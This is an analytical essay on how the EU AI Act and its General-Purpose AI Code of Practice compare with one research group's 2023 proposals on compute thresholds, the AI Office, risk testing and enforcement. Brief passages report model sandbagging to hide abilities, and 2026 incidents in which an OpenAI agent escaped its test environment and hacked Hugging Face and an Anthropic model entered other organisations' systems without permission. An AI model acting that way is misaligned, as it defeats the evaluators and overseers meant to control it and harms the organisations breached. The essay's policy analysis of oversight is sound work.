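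The JRC has meanwhile collected studies on tests that rely less on compute. Between September 2024 and June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six reports. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose combining scores from several benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. They would weight each benchmark statistically, based on how scores vary together across models. The authority would then choose a reference model to set the threshold, and models that reach it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

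This is close to what Bas wanted to leave open in 2023, and it has to deal with the problems he raised. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the method every six months and taking measures against developers who deliberately make their models underperform. Another of the reports, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), covers a model's reach, which is related to Bas's criterion of user numbers. According to the editors' note in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the studies give their authors' opinions, not the Commission's position.

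### Open-source models

In the October position paper, Bas recommended that developers of frontier models comply with the Act even if they release the models under an open-source licence. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it, so Bas argued that testing before release is even more important for these models than for those available only through an API. He was willing to exempt less capable open-source models, because outside researchers can use them to find flaws and study how AI works.

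The Act divides open-source models in much the same way. Article 53 exempts their developers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from informing the companies that build on the model. The developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 similarly exempts those based outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the Article 53 exemption, and their developers have extra duties under Article 55.

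The outcome therefore matches the proposal, but this is weak evidence that ORCG influenced it. As Bas noted, Parliament's and the Council's drafts both already applied their rules regardless of licence, so he was asking negotiators to keep what was already there. ORCG also wanted developers to remain partly liable for harm caused by their open models, but the Act has no such rule.

How much the rule covers depends on the threshold. Falcon 180B, a downloadable model, is above ORCG's threshold but well below the Act's, so the strictest duties would not apply to it unless the Commission designated it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, also downloadable, is above both thresholds at an estimated 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP.

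### A separate AI Office

ORCG also wanted the AI Office to be an independent body with legal personality, able to sign contracts and take binding decisions in its own name. Citing work by The Future Society, Bas argued that a well-resourced agency would enforce the Act more effectively and carry more weight abroad than a mere coordination mechanism. The office would set the thresholds for frontier models, bring together companies and experts working on evaluations, and assess large-scale risks. Bas also suggested that developers appoint compliance staff, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms.

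Legislators kept the name "AI Office" but did not make the office independent. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The Commission adopts formal decisions against developers, as a 2026 implementing regulation on EUR-Lex confirms. It has been able to use its investigative powers, through the AI Office, since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

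So the Office's powers go well beyond coordination, but it is not independent of the Commission's other priorities. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that commissioners were still undecided about stricter regulation because it might cause economic and geopolitical harm. An independent agency would have been freer to apply the existing rules without weighing such concerns, though it could not have adopted new laws.

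Independence would not have guaranteed enough staff, either. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people at the Office work on AI safety, and the *New York Times* article in Uuk's newsletter found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement. A new agency would also have needed an EU budget and would have had to recruit from the same small group of experts.

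In its early 2024 retrospective, ORCG applauded the creation of the AI Office, called it "a unique agency in the world" and offered to support its work.

### ORCG's influence on the compute rule

In the same retrospective, ORCG says that it contributed information to the compute rule. This is plausible, because the two papers it had written on the subject by the end of 2023 explain how to measure compute, how many models a given threshold would cover and why the threshold would need updates. A negotiator would have needed this kind of information.

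But the final rule differs from those papers on the two most specific points, the level of the threshold and the decision to put it in the law. Legislators did not explain in Recital 111 why they chose 10²⁵. If ORCG's information reached them, it may have helped persuade them to use compute as a criterion, but they did not adopt its number.

They also had other sources for the tiered approach, which Bas credits to two publications from 2023. One was a July publication by Kai Zenner, who ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. The other was by Nicolas Moës and Frank Ryan of The Future Society. Bas wrote the research note partly to give the Spanish presidency's new category a workable definition, so the note cannot have inspired the presidency's proposal, though it could have affected how negotiators filled in the details.

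Governments also already knew about compute thresholds. The US executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU had its own technical advice, because the JRC had supported work on the Act since 2020. Anyone in Brussels could also consult Epoch's database directly.

ORCG probably added to the technical case for a compute threshold, but the Act might well have included one without ORCG's work. Only a negotiator's account, or correspondence showing that someone used ORCG's figures, could settle whether ORCG influenced the threshold.

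## Risk management in the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2026

The Code is closer to ORCG's 2023 position than the Act is. Developers that sign it must normally let independent experts test a model before release, and they may release it only if they judge its risks acceptable. But they set their own limits for acceptable risk, and most of the post-release safeguards ORCG wanted appear in the Code only as examples.

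### Drafting the Code

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models and mitigate risks, but gives few details on how to do so. Metaverse Law's *The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Act as a framework that leaves such details to standards and codes. Bas and colleagues had suggested a similar division in their journal article. This division suited a field whose testing methods were changing quickly, but it also postponed some of the hardest arguments until after the vote.

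The AI Office began work on the Code with a consultation that closed in September 2024. The form, available in COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act*, was open to developers, companies that build on their models, academics, civil society, rightsholders and public authorities. Its questions covered transparency, copyright, and how to classify, assess and reduce systemic risks.

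Independent experts then led the drafting in four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, and together produced the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's *Código de buenas prácticas de la IA de finalidad general* says that nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, plus member states and observers. Developers also had their own workshop, according to ESMARTCITY (2024), a Spanish news site.

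The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The third draft contained 16 safety commitments for models with systemic risk (ESMARTCITY, 2025), while the final Code has ten. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the final text was due in May 2025 but appeared on 10 July.

ORCG wrote in its 2024 review that it took part in "several working groups", but did not name them or describe its contributions. No consultation response or comment on the drafts is public under the name of ORCG or Bas. Confidentiality rules may explain part of this. The European AI Office promised to keep answers confidential in its *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). Organisations could still publish their own comments. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of a computing society, did so in *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence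 Survey* (2024), as did CAIDP, a digital policy group that belonged to three of the working groups.

### From the framework to the decision to release

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the final text. Under the Code, a developer first writes a *framework*, a document describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. In it, the developer states when it will run extra tests, for instance when training compute reaches a certain level, and estimates when its models will become riskier than any it has built so far. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year after release and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.

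This resembles the "responsible scaling policy" that Bas recommended in October 2023, under which a company pauses if dangerous capabilities emerge before its protections are ready. The Code also commits developers to some testing during training, which Bas had wanted the EU only to encourage. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, the Commission has since considered combining developers' forecasts into an industry-wide picture.

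The next step is to identify the risks. Developers must always assess four of them:

- **Weapons.** The model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident of this kind.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
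- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Bas had identified deception and autonomous replication as dangerous capabilities, and the Code lists both under loss of control. But his draft wording also covered risks to fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Under the Code, developers must consider these risks but may conclude that they are not systemic. A developer might argue, for example, that discriminatory answers are not specific to the most advanced models.

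For each systemic risk, the developer writes scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. For cyber offence, it might describe how criminals could attack a hospital network, test how much of the attack the model can carry out, and rate the result on a risk matrix. Bas had recommended borrowing scenario analysis, expert consultation and risk matrices from other industries, and the Code includes all three.

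The rules on testing also address Bas's concern that a model could pass its tests and become more dangerous later. Testers must put at least as much effort into drawing out the model's abilities as likely attackers would, and must give it the tools that customers are expected to use. The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Bas had left it to later standards to decide how thorough testing should be.

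The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, a step that Article 55 does not mention. It usually defines *risk tiers* based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, one tier might cover models that only repeat textbook knowledge, while a higher tier might cover models that can guide a novice through the whole process. The developer describes the safeguards that each tier requires and adds a safety margin for errors in its assessment. If the risks are unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, improve the safeguards and reassess the risks.

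Bas's draft wording set a similar test but left it undefined. The Code provides a procedure for applying the test but lets each developer set the limit. Two companies could therefore reach different decisions about equally dangerous models, and competition gives each a reason to be lenient.

Developers must also protect unreleased models against theft. Their security must withstand an attack at least as strong as one by ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to €1 million. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one. ORCG had wanted developers to be liable when poor security led to a leak, but the Code deals only with prevention.

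All this goes into a *model report*, which explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report at least every six months.

The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it already has an interim version and believes the developer is acting in good faith. Developers do not need the Office's approval for the release. ORCG's proposal to register the largest systems three months before sale would have given authorities more warning.

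Within companies, the Code favours a board committee that oversees risk and a senior executive who monitors it and does not also run research or products. This is similar to the compliance function Bas suggested, and it adds a check that Article 55 lacks.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluation before release, which the Act leaves optional, is the clearest example of something ORCG wanted that legislators left out and the Code added. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and be financially and operationally independent of the developer, which must give them adequate access, information and time.

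One of the two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on a particular risk. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model would often qualify.

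That is reasonable if outsiders tested the earlier model, but the Code does not require this. A developer can use any model released before the Code's publication as the reference if it knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to consider the model's risks unacceptable.

The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risks. Under either exception, the developer must justify the omission in the model report.

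ORCG's position paper contains neither exception, but it also does not cover what should happen if evaluators are scarce. Bas wanted independent auditors to lead the testing, whereas the Code adds their work to the developer's own evaluations and lets the developer choose the auditors.

The value of outside testing also depends on how much access testers have to the model. In comments on the Commission's own evaluations, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that testing through an API can miss some systemic risks. It cites a warning from METR, an independent evaluator, that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed to hide its abilities. ORCG's June 2023 report had accepted auditing through an API as one option. The Code allows for deeper access where appropriate, including to a model's internal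 activity and its *chains of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

### After release

Once a model is on the market, the developer must monitor its abilities and effects, including in the developer's own products. The Code lists possible methods, such as user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and privacy-preserving logs of requests and answers. Bas had wanted to require logs for models offered through an API, but under the Code a developer can omit them if its other monitoring is adequate.

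Staged access is also optional unless the risks would be unacceptable without it. A developer might open its API only to vetted users at first, which would involve something like ORCG's customer checks, and admit more people if monitoring finds no problems. It could also delay making the model available for download.

The Code goes further than the position paper on independent evaluation. Developers must give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

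The Code also sets deadlines for the incident reports that Article 55 requires. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident.

| Incident | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | Within 5 days |
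| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | Within 15 days |

The Code does not create either of the two shared databases of incidents and risks that ORCG proposed in June 2023. Developers must consider near misses when they reassess risks, but other companies may never learn of them.

### Objections from industry and civil society

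Technology companies mostly objected to the burden of compliance. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) quotes the Computer & Communications Industry Association as saying that the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Some industry commenters on the third draft also wanted outside evaluation to be voluntary, because the Act allows internal testing. That is a fair reading of Recital 114, but the Code itself is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways.

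In a statement about the burden, which Zacherl reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety groups said they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. If the compute threshold covered many more, they wanted the Commission to change it or make exemptions easier. The chapter also has simpler requirements for small companies.

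Civil society groups and some legislators thought the drafts were too weak. In March 2025, negotiators of the Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary" (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). They said this was never the intention of the trilogue. CAIDP likewise warned that the third draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act.

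The final text partly addresses this criticism because developers must consider these risks, but it guarantees a full assessment only for the four risks on the fixed list. That list fits ORCG's focus on catastrophic risks better than it fits the concerns of rights organisations.

In its comments, *EU AI Act*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face criticised the third draft for discouraging developers from sharing evaluations. The final preamble recognises the benefits of sharing methods, but the Code does not require developers to share them.

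The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also wanted a whistleblower reporting channel, 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, and regular updates, for instance every two years.

### Signatories and enforcement

By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, but it is still bound by Article 55.

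The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, but for models already on the market by August 2025 they start in August 2027. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit at roughly a third of the size the chairs had wanted for AI safety.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

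Virkkunen told Euractiv, a news outlet on EU affairs, that the questions concern protection against theft, outside evaluators' access, responses to outside safety advice, and monitoring after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). ORCG had raised most of these subjects in 2023, but the Code and two serious incidents in the summer of 2026 explain the questions more directly.

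In the first case, an OpenAI agent, a model able to act on its own, broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In a similar case, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. The companies volunteered documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

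It is unclear whether the Act covers such cases. Lawyers told reporters that its research exemption excludes testing from the Act, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. If the lawyers are right, the Code's commitments on testing and containment during development may have little legal force.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. On 6 December 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal probes of both companies could open that month.

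Nicolas Moës was one of the experts ORCG relied on in 2023, when Bas cited his work on tiers and on the AI Office. He is now vice-chair of the Act's Scientific Panel, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The panel advises the Office on general-purpose models. In early 2024, ORCG offered to support the panel, but nothing public indicates that it has done so.

### The 2026 amendments

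The Digital Omnibus mostly changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, reports that a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. Civil society groups had opposed the proposal in Amnesty International's open letter *Safeguard the AI Act*, arguing that it went far beyond technical changes.

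The amendments did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models or change the compute threshold. A company selling a hiring tool has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, while the developer of a new model that the tool runs on already faces enforcement. The Commission designed the Act in 2021 around uses of AI, but the rules on models are taking effect before many of the rules on high-risk uses.

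ORCG appears to have published no assessment of the final Code, its enforcement or the Omnibus. In its early 2024 retrospective, it called the Act "an important first step" whose effectiveness would depend on implementation and compliance.
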